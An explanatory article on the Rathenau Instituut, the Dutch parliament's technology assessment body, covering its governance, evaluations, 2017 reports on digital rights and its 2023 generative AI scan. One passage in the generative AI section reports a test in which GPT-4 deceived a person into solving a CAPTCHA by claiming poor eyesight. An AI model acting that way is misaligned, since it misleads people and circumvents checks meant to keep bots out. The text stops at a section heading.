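# The Rathenau Instituut: technology assessment for the Dutch parliament and its work on AI

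## What the institute is and how it advises parliament

The Rathenau Instituut is a research institute in The Hague. Its staff of about sixty study how science and technology affect society, and they share their findings with the Dutch parliament, the ministries and the public. According to the institute's *Who we are*, the national government provides most of its funding, but the institute works independently of the government, much as universities do.

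The institute has two tasks. The older one is technology assessment, which is research and debate on the social, ethical and legal effects of a technology, meant to inform decisions while people can still change them. The other is studying how the Dutch science system works, from research budgets to researchers' careers.

### Technology assessment as a method

A technology assessment begins before the consequences of a technology have settled. Researchers describe what the technology can do and who wants to use it, identify which groups stand to gain or lose and where they disagree, and set out what government could do. In a self-evaluation covering 2000 to 2005, the Rathenau Instituut (2006) contrasted this with university research, which is mostly driven by curiosity. The institute's studies have to be usable in policy, debate and politics. At that time, a subject also entered the programme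 only if it had a scientific or technological component, it mattered politically, socially or morally, and work on it would stimulate debate.

A February 2025 study of neurotechnology, requested by the interior ministry, follows these steps closely. It is a 77-page Rathenau Scan, the institute's format for short studies of emerging technologies. The study begins with the technology and its market. Neurotechnology measures or influences brain activity, and until recently its users were mainly doctors. Developers are now also targeting education, defence and the courts, and the institute expects more consumer products in the coming years, such as earbuds and headbands that record brain activity and connect to a phone.

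The scan then covers possible uses and the opportunities and risks for public values. The institute uses that term for what digital technology can put at stake, such as privacy, autonomy, safety, equal treatment and democratic control. Ethicists and lawyers warn that outsiders could gain access to people's mental states, which would threaten cognitive freedom and mental integrity. The scan ends with a review of existing policy and options for policymakers. In its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the Rathenau Instituut describes the scan as a plea for protecting brain data at the European level. The institute gave the House (the Tweede Kamer, the lower chamber) the same message for a debate on emerging technologies, and in November 2025 it explained the findings at a Council of Europe meeting in Strasbourg.

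Since the 1990s, the institute's evaluators have repeatedly asked how far it may go beyond listing options to arguing for a particular course of action.

### From NOTA to the Rathenau Instituut

The government founded the institute in 1986 as NOTA, the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, to bring more considerations and more groups into decisions about science and technology. In 1994 it was renamed after Gerhart Rathenau (1911–1989), who had led the committee from which it originated. The institute considers him one of the first people to shape Dutch research and technology policy, and its 2025 annual report summarises his message as a call to let citizens join the discussion of technology's effects on society.

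An outside committee evaluated the institute in 1999 and called its report *Niet kiezen, maar verhelderen* (Not choosing but clarifying). The committee wanted the institute to stir up discussion without taking sides. It thought the institute was too small to do its own research, so it advised bringing in guest researchers and outside experts. The institute largely did so, but by 2006 it thought this had not worked well. Staff needed in-house knowledge to respond quickly to the news, and the public and the media took them more seriously as experts when they had done the research themselves.

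The institute took on its second task in 2004, after the education minister complained that important questions about science policy went unanswered or needed ad hoc studies, and asked for one accessible overall picture. The new department opened in the autumn of 2005 with four people, and its statistics on research spending became a standard source for Dutch science policy. The evaluation committee's *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017) warned that demand for figures could push technology assessment, the institute's older task, into the background, and that the 2016 merger of the two departments added to this risk. A later evaluation committee judged in 2023 that the institute had contained it.

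### Who decides

The ministerial decree that founded the institute sets its tasks, guarantees its independence and requires an outside evaluation every five years. The education ministry appoints board members on the recommendation of the sitting board, after consulting the Scientific Council for Government Policy and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW).

The KNAW employs the institute's staff, and its president legally represents the institute. The KNAW must also pass on the government's money to the institute without delay, but it has no control over what the institute studies or concludes.

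That control lies with the board, which had eight members in 2025. The board sets the strategy and adopts the work programme, while the KNAW's own board must also approve the annual budget and financial report. A director prepares and carries out the board's decisions and runs the institute from day to day. The work programme goes to both chambers of parliament with the minister's view attached, and they decide whether and how to discuss it. Parliament can request studies, and often does, but it does not set the institute's agenda.

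The institute aims to spend about 80% of its plannable capacity on the work programme and the rest on outside requests, tenders and events in the news. The Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023) (Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2017–2022), the second of two recent evaluations, criticises how the institute picks subjects within either part, which was not always clear even to people involved with it. Simone Buitendijk, then vice-chancellor of the University of Leeds, chaired the evaluation committee. Dutch ministers call it the Buitendijk committee, and they call the one behind the 2017 evaluation the Cramer committee, after Jacqueline Cramer.

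Jan Staman, Melanie Peters and Eefje Cuppen have led the institute, in that order. Peters was director for most of the period 2017 to 2022 and died in the summer of 2021. Henk de Jong then served as interim director for a year, and Cuppen took over on 1 October 2022.

In 2025 the institute had an income of €7.143 million and spent €7.267 million, leaving a deficit of €124,000. Of the income, €6.021 million was basic funding from the education ministry, paid through the KNAW, and €1.096 million came from outside projects and staff secondments. The outside clients included the European Union, Dutch ministries and research funders. Before accepting a project, the institute checks that it fits the tasks in the founding decree and that staff will be free to publish.

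The Rathenau Instituut wants to keep outside funding at or below 20%, and its annual report puts the 2025 figure at 18% of basic funding, or about 15% of total income. Basic funding has grown from €4.697 million in 2021, so the institute has not had to depend on commissions.

### What parliament receives

The institute's main products are reports, of which it published more than a hundred between 2017 and 2022, including *Urgent Upgrade*, on public values in the digital society. Rathenau Scans, such as the later one on generative AI, cover new technologies more briefly. Messages to Parliament are even shorter papers that draw on the institute's existing research to brief members before a debate. The format dates back to at least 2000. Four Messages from that year, each 12 to 24 pages long, covered subjects as different as mink farming and predictive medicine.

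Researchers do much of this work in person, giving technical briefings, sitting at round tables in the House and answering members' questions. In the spring of 2025 they taught a closed breakfast session on AI in education for members of two House committees. It focused on what a member needs to understand about AI to weigh the values at stake. The institute also has parliamentary liaisons. In 2017 the only liaison was a senior researcher who spent half her working week on the role and had earlier been seconded to parliament for two years.

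The institute holds dialogues to bring in people who would never read a report. For one on embryo models (structures grown from stem cells that resemble embryos), researchers spoke with more than 600 people at events such as the Lowlands festival. Political debate had focused on protecting the embryo and advancing science, but participants also cared about the purpose of the research and what people would eventually do with the models. The institute runs a similar programme on the digital future.

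When the House wants a full study, one of its committees makes a proposal and the House's presidium puts it to the members for approval. The institute often cites *Working on the Robot Society*, from 2015, as an example. The House committee on social affairs and employment had asked what researchers knew about technology and jobs. All parties had a seat on the supervisory committee, and its members described the report as "from all of them". The House held an expert meeting on the options and asked the government to respond, and the Social and Economic Council used the report for its own advice on robots and work. This account comes from the institute's self-assessment, but members who help to supervise a study do have a reason to read it.

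Every project plan must include the intended impact as well as the planned output. The director, the chief scientist and a colleague from outside the project all read the draft before publication. Some projects also have an outside advisory committee, which a board member usually chairs.

### The 2017 evaluation and the academy

The Cramer committee had no agreed criteria for evaluating the institute, because the standard protocol for Dutch research institutes did not fit an organisation that exists to inform debate, and nobody had written another. The committee therefore relied heavily on the institute's self-assessment. It also made a one-day visit in September 2017, held separate interviews with six outsiders, and used three external reviews of one publication each. In addition, it had an image survey and a media analysis, both commissioned by the institute.

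The Rathenau Instituut evaluation committee praised the institute's impartiality and found its studies balanced and free of recommendations. It urged the institute to keep them that way, since a full range of options lets politicians make up their own minds. However, the same evaluation also lists, from the institute's perspective, what independence allows it to do, including giving solicited and unsolicited recommendations. The institute had no written protocol for separating options from recommendations, and the management team personally made sure the two stayed separate.

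The committee had little evidence on parliament. It invited eight members of parliament, but seven did not reply and the other could not come and gave an interview instead. In the image survey, focus groups gave the institute an impact score of 72% for policy and 33% for political debate. The committee said it found the institute's contribution to political debate hard to assess, though its figures suggested a closer relationship with parliament.

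The committee found that the institute was content to stay under the KNAW, but the KNAW no longer wanted this. The KNAW pointed out that the institute did not do basic research and so did not belong among its research institutes. Both bodies also advised on science, and they sometimes got in each other's way. The KNAW was also legally responsible for an organisation whose work it could not control. The committee looked at ways to make the institute fully separate and found none that met the legal and political requirements. As a compromise, it proposed a foundation with its own board and employees that would remain associated with the KNAW and continue to buy services such as housing and IT from it.

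The foundation did not come about. In April 2018 Ingrid van Engelshoven, the education minister, replied to the House and promised to explore the institute's position with both parties, including whether a foundation was necessary and desirable (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* [Letter from the Minister of Education, Culture and Science], 2018). A governance document followed in 2019, setting out each side's role and the institute's independence within the KNAW. The directors of the two organisations also began to meet regularly.

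By 2023 the institute's board saw no reason for further changes, and the Buitendijk committee was convinced that the document had met the concern behind the 2017 proposal. The best available explanation for why the institute was still under the KNAW in 2025 is that the parties repaired the arrangement instead of replacing it. The committee reported that both sides were satisfied, but none of the five outside stakeholders it lists as interviewees spoke for the KNAW. The KNAW had been the unhappy party, so the committee should have checked the academy's consent more directly.

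### The 2023 evaluation

The Buitendijk committee published its report on 16 October 2023, a year later than planned because of Peters's death. (The institute's 2025 annual report refers to an evaluation in 2024.) This time there was a protocol, which the institute had written at the minister's request. The members read a self-evaluation with more than fifty annexes, visited for a day and spoke with the five outsiders, one of whom was the former interim director. They also used a peer review in which six experts had judged six reports. Most scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. There were a few 2s, mainly because some reports did not make clear who they were for.

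The committee was very positive about the institute's impact, quality, organisation and efficiency, but the institute had arranged the peer review itself. It had also paid the consultancy Berenschot for a stakeholder study in 2022, and Berenschot then supplied the committee's secretary and support staff. None of this makes the verdict wrong, but it calls for some caution because much of the evidence reached the committee through the institute or its contractor.

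The third appendix gives the institute's own indicators, for only three of the six years under review:

| Indicator | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| Other publications | 174 | 163 | 100 |
| Mentions in the media | 540 | 423 | 258 |
| Unique website visitors | 129,501 | 195,840 | 145,161 |
| Appearances as expert or panel member | 61 | 86 | 39 |
| Mentions in official parliamentary papers | 532 | 584 | 256 |
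| Letters and reports to parliament citing the institute's publications | 143 | 148 | 85 |
| Parliamentary debates in which speakers used its work | 26 | 9 | 14 |

Almost all the figures fell in 2022, and mentions in parliamentary papers fell by more than half. The institute had an interim director for much of that year, which may have contributed, but three years are too few to tell a trend from a dip. The committee noticed that the institute had become less prominent in public debate and asked it to be more visible, but did not discuss the fall in the parliamentary figures.

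The committee acknowledged that such counts have limits. Nobody can trace a change in policy directly to a report, and the committee saw no use in collecting more numbers. It asked for qualitative measures alongside them, with more attention to unforeseen and long-term effects. It also loosened the rule about neutrality by saying that an independent institute may take a position, provided that it argues the position well and serves no other interest. The neurotechnology scan fits this view better than it fits the 2017 advice.

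The institute's board accepted most of this in its formal response to the evaluation, the Rathenau Instituut's *Bestuurlijke reactie evaluatierapport* (2023). It resisted one recommendation, that the institute should do less research of its own and more synthesis of other people's. The board argued that without its own research the institute could not properly judge the work of others. The same dispute had arisen in 1999 and drawn the same answer. Robbert Dijkgraaf, by then education minister, did not settle it. In the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2023), he said the balance between research and synthesis came up repeatedly in his conversations with the institute. He endorsed the call for qualitative measures and said that relations with the KNAW now worked satisfactorily.

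The institute then extended the lines of its work programme from two years to six, with a check every two years. Six sounding-board groups, each chaired by a board member, have replaced the single programme council, whose members were often too far removed from the work. The board and management also agreed to have outside scientists and users judge the quality of a selection of the institute's products every two years, and expected the first results in early 2026.

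### EPTA and the distance to Brussels

The Buitendijk committee was also concerned that the institute seemed to stand at some distance from the European policy agenda, even though much of the law on digital technology now comes from the European Union. The board replied that it followed that agenda closely and would look for ways to make its influence more visible, within its limited capacity.

The institute works with its counterparts abroad mainly through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), a group of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. Members compare methods and write joint reports. In October 2025, four of the institute's researchers ran a workshop on inflated expectations of new technology at an EPTA meeting in Bern. On 8 December, the institute helped organise, on EPTA's behalf, a meeting of European scientific advisory bodies in Brussels.

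The next day the institute took its EPTA colleagues to the European Parliament. It had planned the programme with two fellow members, from Austria and Catalonia, and with STOA, the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, which commissions technology assessments. The French president of EPTA presented the network's 2025 report on the energy transition, to which the institute had contributed the Dutch chapter, and discussed it with an official from the European Commission's energy department. The institute says the visit was meant to give a better view of how European policy is made and how EPTA and European policymakers could exchange information. That is a basic aim for an institute with nearly forty years of practice in The Hague, and it suggests that the committee had a point.

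## The 2017 reports on public values and human rights

In 2017 the institute published two reports on how digital technology affects people's rights. *Urgent Upgrade* (*Opwaarderen* in Dutch) appeared in February in reply to a question from the Senate, the upper chamber of the Dutch parliament. *Human Rights in the Robot Age* followed in May as a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, where members of national parliaments meet in Strasbourg. Both reports built on ideas that Rinie van Est, a researcher at the institute, had worked on for years.

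### Intimate technology

*Making Perfect Life*, a Rathenau Instituut project for STOA, covered the engineering of living artefacts, the body, the brain and intelligent artefacts. The researchers saw two long-term trends behind all four. Biology is becoming technology, as when scientists clone sheep or grow heart valves, and technology is becoming biology, as when machines recognise and respond to human emotions. In the final report, *Making Perfect Life* (European Parliament, 2012), they pointed to regulatory challenges in every case they had studied.

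*Intimate technology* (Van Est, 2014) describes both trends in daily life. Technology is entering our bodies, as brain implants do. It comes between us when people meet and present themselves through social media. It gathers knowledge about us, for example when a smart camera measures someone's heart rate from images of their skin. It is also starting to behave like us, as lifelike chatbots do. In the preface, Jan Staman, then the director, added that technology was settling "very close to us", with computers moving from the desk to the pocket and soon to a pair of glasses. He thought the most sensitive questions were about using information technology to influence behaviour, and that politicians had barely begun to deal with them, apart from privacy.

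The Rathenau Instituut's *Working on the robot society*, which van Est edited with Linda Kool in 2015, also examined technology's effect on employment. Information technology raises productivity. Economists used to agree that innovation does not reduce employment, but that consensus had been weakening since 2010.

Kool then became the lead author of *Urgent Upgrade*. Van Est had asked how close technology comes to a person. *Urgent Upgrade* also examined who was responsible for the consequences, and which problems Dutch institutions were addressing and which they were missing.

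### A question about a committee

*Urgent Upgrade* originated in a Senate debate in September 2014 on privacy and the oversight of the intelligence services, about a year after a Dutch newspaper had reported on documents from Edward Snowden. Senator Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled a motion, which senators from five other parties signed. It asked the government to have the institute investigate whether the country needed a committee to advise on the ethics of digitisation. The interior ministry sent the institute the formal request a year later.

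In *Urgent Upgrade*, Kool, Timmer and colleagues (2017) examined whether Dutch laws and institutions could cope with digitisation. They chose eight fields of technology they expected to shape society over the next 10 to 15 years: robotics, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with an internet connection), biometrics, persuasive technology, digital platforms, virtual and augmented reality, artificial intelligence and big data.

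These technologies increasingly work together in a loop. A system measures something in the physical world, analyses the data and immediately uses the result to intervene. A smart home, for instance, measures the temperature, works out what the occupants prefer and adjusts the thermostat. The same loop can steer people, and this is why the authors saw a new phase in digitisation and a threat to public values. They grouped the issues under seven themes:

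| Theme | Examples of what is at stake |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Data protection, mental privacy, surveillance |
| Autonomy | Freedom of choice, manipulation, paternalism |
| Safety and security | Identity fraud, information security, physical safety |
| Control over technology | Transparent algorithms, responsibility, unpredictability |
| Human dignity | Dehumanisation, loss of skills, unemployment |
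| Equity and equality | Discrimination, exclusion, stigmatisation |
| Balances of power | Unfair competition, exploitation, relations between citizens, companies and government |

Police software that predicts crime shows how the loop can go wrong. If police send more officers to a neighbourhood because of a prediction, they record more offences, and the new records lead the software to predict still more crime there. The authors also mentioned American courts, where software that estimates whether a suspect will reoffend had discriminated in some cases.

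### Where oversight fell short

Kool and colleagues then looked at what scientists, human rights bodies, civil society groups, regulators and politicians were doing about each issue. Protection was most developed for privacy, personal data and security, where regulators were gaining powers and European rules were becoming stricter. The gaps mainly concerned equality, autonomy, dignity, responsibility and the power of companies and government over individuals.

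The authors identified five "blind spots". Politicians were slow to turn new ethical issues into policy, and ministries did not coordinate enough. Fundamental rights needed better protection in the digital society. Regulators needed to be stronger and consult each other more. Companies had yet to take on new responsibilities for their digital products, and the groups that could speak up for the public needed support.

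Public services posed a particular problem because private companies increasingly supplied the software, which often left regulators without the information and powers to check how it worked. The Rathenau Instituut wanted the government to set conditions when buying such systems, such as transparency for complex algorithms, so that developers would take them into account from the start.

They concluded that a committee could not close these gaps. They argued that politicians and companies might leave difficult questions to it and wait, and that they had already done much of a committee's groundwork in the study. These arguments are reasonable, but the institute had an interest in the answer, since a standing committee would have worked on the same subject as the institute.

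The authors proposed five actions instead. The cabinet took thirteen months to reply, and its reply covered both 2017 reports. The interior minister, Ollongren (2018), in *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Letter from the Minister of the Interior and Kingdom Relations), expressed much appreciation and accepted some of the proposals:

| Proposal in *Urgent Upgrade* | Cabinet's reply in March 2018 |
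|---|---|
| A working group of several ministries to develop a government vision | Agreed, under the interior ministry |
| Stronger regulators | A larger budget for the data protection authority, rising to €7 million extra from 2019 |
| A "Digitisation Agreement" on the duties of companies, government and civil society | No commitment |
| A national debate on public values | A promise of broader dialogues, which had so far focused on privacy |
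| Regular debates in both chambers of parliament | No commitment |

The extra money nearly doubled the data protection authority's budget, but it went to the area where the institute had found oversight was already most developed. Some of the other measures Ollongren listed, such as heavier fines for breaking privacy law, dated from 2016, so the report cannot have led to them.

Ollongren also referred to the institute's proposals as recommendations, which the Cramer committee had praised it for avoiding.

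### The 2018 digitalisation strategy

In June 2018 the cabinet published its first joint strategy on digitalisation, the *Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (Dutch Digitalisation Strategy) (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2018). The 2023 evaluation calls *Urgent Upgrade* an important basis for the strategy. The strategy's text supports this claim for one chapter.

Chapter 8 of the strategy, on fundamental rights and ethics, addresses the same issues as *Urgent Upgrade*. The cabinet asks how to stop big data from excluding particular groups, how far persuasive technology may limit autonomy, and how to protect human dignity when people use robots. It also promises the working group, which is the clearest link between the report and the strategy because Ollongren had announced it three months earlier in direct response to the institute.

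But the chapter takes up only three of the strategy's 46 pages. The cabinet mainly wanted the Netherlands to become Europe's digital leader, and most of the other chapters cover subjects such as small businesses, farming, energy, skills and competition. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018) (Letter from the Minister for Legal Protection), sent to the Senate in July, describes the strategy as a product of the coalition agreement.

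The same letter shows that the working group's task had narrowed. Ollongren had wanted it to develop a vision on digitalisation, public values and human rights, but by July it was due to start in the autumn and concentrate on AI and ethics. In the letter, the minister, Sander Dekker, was replying to Senator Duthler, one of the signatories of the 2014 motion, who now wanted the government to investigate whether the digital transformation needed further rules. Dekker advised the Senate to reject this because enough projects were already under way.

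The institute gave its opinion in September 2018, when a House committee held a round table on the strategy. In *Digitaliseringsstrategie in de praktijk* (The Digitalisation Strategy in Practice, 2018), the institute welcomed a clear and necessary broadening of the policy agenda. But it found concrete measures mainly on digital security, while the cabinet was still mostly gathering knowledge on fundamental rights and the digital economy. It also thought the cabinet was reacting to incidents, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, when it should have been looking ahead. One would expect a more favourable assessment if the institute's report had been the strategy's foundation.

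The follow-up report, *Directed digitalisation* (Kool, Dujso and van Est, 2018), similarly concluded that the Netherlands as a whole had become more aware of digitalisation's effects on society, but that government and companies still had to develop their activities further.

### How "public values" spread

The institute says that *Urgent Upgrade* helped make public values central to the Dutch debate, and some outside evidence supports this. In a motion tabled in the parliamentary year 2017–2018, House members Van Dam and Van der Molen asked the government for a "value-driven" approach to digitalisation that would draw on reports by the institute and by the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the cabinet on long-term questions.

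The Council of State (Raad van State, 2018), which advises the government on legislation, noted that protecting fundamental rights and public values was one of five goals in the government's new digital agenda, and asked how the government would achieve these goals in practice. The Council had prepared its advice partly through talks with the institute.

The term spread, and the institute was close to the people using it, but other bodies were working on the same subject. Minister Ollongren pointed out that the Scientific Council had warned about the effects of digital technology in 2011 and 2016. She thought the institute's human rights report was new in that it looked at several technologies together and at a broad range of rights and values.

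### Two new human rights

Van Est and Gerritsen wrote *Human rights in the robot age* (2017) for Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe who was preparing a report on AI and human rights. The Assembly commissioned and paid for the study. Van Est had earlier written *From Bio to NBIC convergence* (2014) for the Council's bioethics committee. NBIC stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, four fields that increasingly drive each other forward.

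Van Est and Gerritsen thought existing human rights gave policymakers a practical starting point for regulating robots and AI, but that some needed to be clarified. They also argued for two new rights: the right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and the right to meaningful human contact.

The right not to be measured, analysed or coached closely matches the steps of the loop in *Urgent Upgrade*. In a Dutch summary of the human rights report, the Rathenau Instituut (2018) gives the example of wearables that collect data on heart rate, emotions and sleep. These devices can be useful, but whoever controls them can also use the data to steer the wearer. A right to refuse the whole process would protect people's choices as well as their data.

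The argument for meaningful human contact starts with care work. If robots take over many of carers' tasks, patients may lose human company and, with it, some of their dignity. Kool and colleagues had raised the same concern when they asked what minimum of human involvement humane care requires.

The Dutch cabinet objected that existing rights were sufficient for the time being. The minister, Ollongren, wrote that human rights apply online as they do offline, and that their wording is open enough for lawmakers and judges to apply them to new technology. She described the first proposal as a right not to be structurally and secretly monitored or influenced, and argued that the right to private life already covered this. The Dutch constitution allows the government to intrude on private life only on the basis of an act of parliament. The European Convention on Human Rights also requires the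 intrusion to be foreseeable and necessary in a democratic society. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, protects people against companies and other private parties through its rules on consent and its right to information.

This answer deals well with secret surveillance, especially by the state, but less well with measurement that people know about. Someone may know that an insurer's app tracks their exercise and still feel unable to say no, and consent protects people only when they can refuse. The institute's English wording covers such cases, but the cabinet's narrower description does not.

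The cabinet was more sympathetic on human contact. Ollongren called it a public value with features of a human right and linked it to human dignity, which European law already protects. The minister agreed that robots should improve human relationships and not replace them, and promised to include the subject in a request for advice from the Scientific Council. Ollongren also considered human contact partly recognised in the GDPR, which requires human intervention in automated decisions with serious consequences. But an official who reviews a computer's decision does not provide the kind of contact a care home patient might miss.

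The cabinet admitted that it could not rule out that the legal system would need adjustment in the near future, and the interior ministry commissioned Utrecht University to research algorithms and fundamental rights.

### The Council of Europe's response

On 28 April 2017, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. It opens with the convergence of the same four fields that van Est had described in 2014. The Assembly was concerned that lawmakers found it increasingly difficult to keep up with science and technology. It believed that protecting human dignity would require new forms of governance and public debate, new legislative mechanisms and, above all, international cooperation.

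The recommendation therefore shares the institute's framework and its emphasis on dignity. This does not prove that the Assembly took them from van Est and Gerritsen, because others had also written about convergence and the Assembly had asked at least one other party for a study.

In its Dutch summary, the Rathenau Instituut also called on the Council of Europe to prepare a convention to protect human rights and dignity in the robot age. The Council adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024, seven years after the report. The order of events alone does not show that the institute's call made a difference, and a treaty on AI need not include either of the two new rights.

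The institute continued to argue for the right not to be measured. SmartHealth's *Rathenau Instituut pleit voor het recht om niet gemeten geanalyseerd of beinvloed* (2019) (Rathenau Instituut argues for the right not to be measured, analysed or influenced) reported on the institute's study of health data, which covered online portals in mental health care, lifestyle and medical apps, personal health records and platforms where citizens share data. The researchers were worried about the limits of people's control over their own health.

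### Algorithms in government

Public bodies were already experimenting with data analysis when the cabinet replied to the 2017 reports. In the Living Lab Big Data project, officials were examining whether such analysis could give them a better view of child abuse and of the routes asylum seekers take. Ollongren wrote that the project had an assessment framework to help protect privacy. *Urgent Upgrade* had asked for broader safeguards, including ways for regulators to monitor how a system is set up and what effects it has.

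The Dutch Digitalisation Strategy dealt with the harder case of a computer making the decision. The GDPR prohibits this in principle, but national lawmakers may allow exceptions if they also protect the people concerned. The cabinet wanted Dutch law to generally permit only automated decisions based on strictly individual characteristics. Decisions based on group characteristics would each need a specific legal basis, with enough safeguards to contain the risks.

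This distinction matters for profiling. An agency uses group characteristics if, for example, it suspects someone of fraud because others in the same postcode committed it. The person may have done nothing unusual, and the extra checks can produce the same self-confirming records as predictive policing. With a specific law, parliament at least has to discuss the method before an agency uses it.

By 2022 the institute had turned to how public bodies could put such values into practice. The House was about to debate the main lines of digital policy, and the cabinet had promised to make public values central. The Rathenau Instituut's *Digitalisering in dienst van de samenleving* (Digitalisation in the Service of Society, 2022), a Message to Parliament, gave members and the cabinet four considerations. One was to monitor whether digital innovations in the public sector work. The institute also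 advised investing in government organisations' ability to weigh public values, and developing innovation and regulation together.

The advice on effectiveness adds to the 2017 list of values. A profiling system that does not find fraud has no benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy, so officials can reject it before considering the more difficult ethical questions.

### Faces, platforms and municipalities

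The Rathenau Instituut's main finding on facial recognition, set out in its 2018 contribution to the House, was that the technology was spreading quickly and raised urgent questions about anonymity and privacy, yet was hardly on the policy agenda.

The main problem for people who work through digital platforms was dependence. Kool and colleagues found that a dominant platform leaves its users with few alternatives, so they increasingly depend on it for their income, and that rules and institutions to deal with this had yet to emerge. The law partly caught up at the end of 2017, when the European Court of Justice clarified Uber's responsibilities for taxi services.

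The institute also wrote guidance for municipalities, which it published in English a year later. *Valuable digitalization* (Van Est, de Bakker et al., 2019) presents ten perspectives from local administrators on socially responsible digitalisation. The main lesson, as the institute summarised it for the House, is that new technology also calls for social and legal innovation, which municipalities, companies and residents have to achieve by working together and experimenting.

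## The 2023 study of generative AI and what followed

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code at a user's request. The American company OpenAI launched the best-known example, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022, and millions of people were soon using it. The interior ministry asked the institute to study the technology's capabilities, its risks and possible government responses. The resulting Rathenau Scan, *Generative AI*, appeared in Dutch in December 2023 and in English in March 2024.

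For this short study, the researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts, most of them professors of law, ethics or AI, and held a workshop with twelve officials from five ministries, half of them from the ministry that had asked for the study. There was still little empirical research on generative AI in practice, so much of what the Rathenau Instituut wrote about the technology's uses came from predictions by researchers, companies and journalists.

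### Four roles and three groups of risks

The researchers looked at education and science, defence and cybersecurity, the labour market, and healthcare. They distinguished four roles that generative AI can play, and had a doubt about each:

| Role | Example | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tool | A student asks a chatbot to explain a subject | Are the answers reliable, and what does the student learn? |
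| Production tool | A writer has a text rewritten in another style | Is the result good, and do people want to hand over the task? |
| Problem solver | A laboratory searches for molecules for a new drug | Is the answer right, and can people see how the system reached it? |
| Experience | Someone treats a chatbot as a friend, or as a copy of a dead relative | Does this enrich people's lives or harm them? |

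The Rathenau Instituut then grouped the risks to public values under three themes. The safety theme covers systems that leak personal data, discriminate or give false information, and people who use them to write malware or make fake pornographic videos. Such problems are hard to prevent because even developers only partly understand how their models work.

The theme of human development concerns how frequent use of generative AI affects people. Students who have a chatbot write every essay may miss the simpler work that would have taught them to write well. People who get used to an endlessly patient chatbot companion may find it harder to deal with other people. Because models are trained on existing works, they can also reinforce artistic styles that are already common.

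Fair distribution is about who benefits and who bears the burdens. Writers and artists objected that developers had trained models on their work. Software could take over some of office workers' tasks, and people in low-wage countries reviewed shocking material for little pay so that chatbots would not reproduce it. Training and running the models also uses a lot of electricity and water.

Effects on democracy come up in all three themes. The Rathenau Instituut feared that cheaply produced disinformation would damage public debate, and that people could flood a public consultation with machine-written submissions. It was also concerned that a few companies decide how to train the models and who may use them. Most of these problems were familiar from older digital technology, but the institute considered some new to Dutch digital policy, such as copyright and the companies' influence on science.

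### Human survival and a dated judgement

Experts disagreed about whether AI could threaten the survival of humanity. Some researchers and technology companies feared that future systems would act with great autonomy on goals that nobody had intended. Others considered this speculative and thought it distracted from harm that generative AI was already causing. The Rathenau Instituut described both positions without choosing between them. It mentioned a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The institute thought that such cases explained why some people feared for humanity's survival.

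The institute's choice of measures was less neutral. None of the five courses of action deals specifically with AI that escapes human control, although the institute did ask for basic research into how models work. Most of its proposals concern problems that regulators already knew about, such as discrimination and disinformation.

The scan's account of what AI can do is now out of date. For example, the researchers explained that a chatbot might fail a maths problem unless the user supplied the steps for solving it. By October 2026, OpenAI was using its models to solve mathematical problems and publishing the results as major academic contributions, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *AI in de wetenschap 5* (AI in Science 5).

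Mathematics is also an exception to the institute's view that when AI is used to solve problems, people need to see how it reached its answer. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so mathematicians do not have to know how an AI system arrived at it, whereas doctors have no such check for a diagnosis.

### The AI Act and its open norms

The institute first proposed making it possible to take harmful applications off the market. For this it relied mainly on the AI Act, the EU law that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that selects job applicants, a developer has to assess whether the system meets requirements for data quality, cybersecurity and other matters. A supervisor can later investigate that assessment and withdraw the system if it doesn't meet the requirements.

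The EU already used this method for product safety. It suits requirements that engineers can measure, such as limits on smartphone radiation. The AI Act extends it to human rights, which are open norms, meaning that the law states them in general terms and leaves others to fill them in. The Rathenau Instituut asked when the risk of discrimination is low enough to be acceptable, and to whom.

An employer that uses AI to select job applicants can test the system for fairness in different ways. One test compares the share of male applicants invited for an interview with the share of female applicants invited. Another compares how often the system rejects suitable men and suitable women. The same system can pass one test and fail the other, and the law's general wording does not specify which test applies.

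The institute expected standards bodies and courts to provide the answer in practice, and wanted politicians and citizens to stay involved. Technical committees write the standards, and few citizens ever hear of their work. This is a stronger objection to the law than its vagueness, because courts have always filled in open norms. Researchers could not remove all bias from models trained on so much data, so a government that tolerated no discrimination at all would have had to ban the models.

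By late 2026 the first course was partly in place. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their market access. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. These powers match what the institute wanted, but negotiators reached their political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, the same month the scan came out. The Act does not include the institute's own idea for strengthening it, a permit that a supervisor would issue in advance.

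The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, has given makers of high-risk AI systems more time. Most of their duties now start in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products, they start in August 2028, a year late. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready, which supports the institute's doubt about open norms.

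A regulator that wants to stop a recruitment system that discriminates therefore still has to rely on older laws. These can be effective. In 2023, for example, the Italian data protection authority used privacy law to ban ChatGPT temporarily while it investigated.

### The other four courses of action

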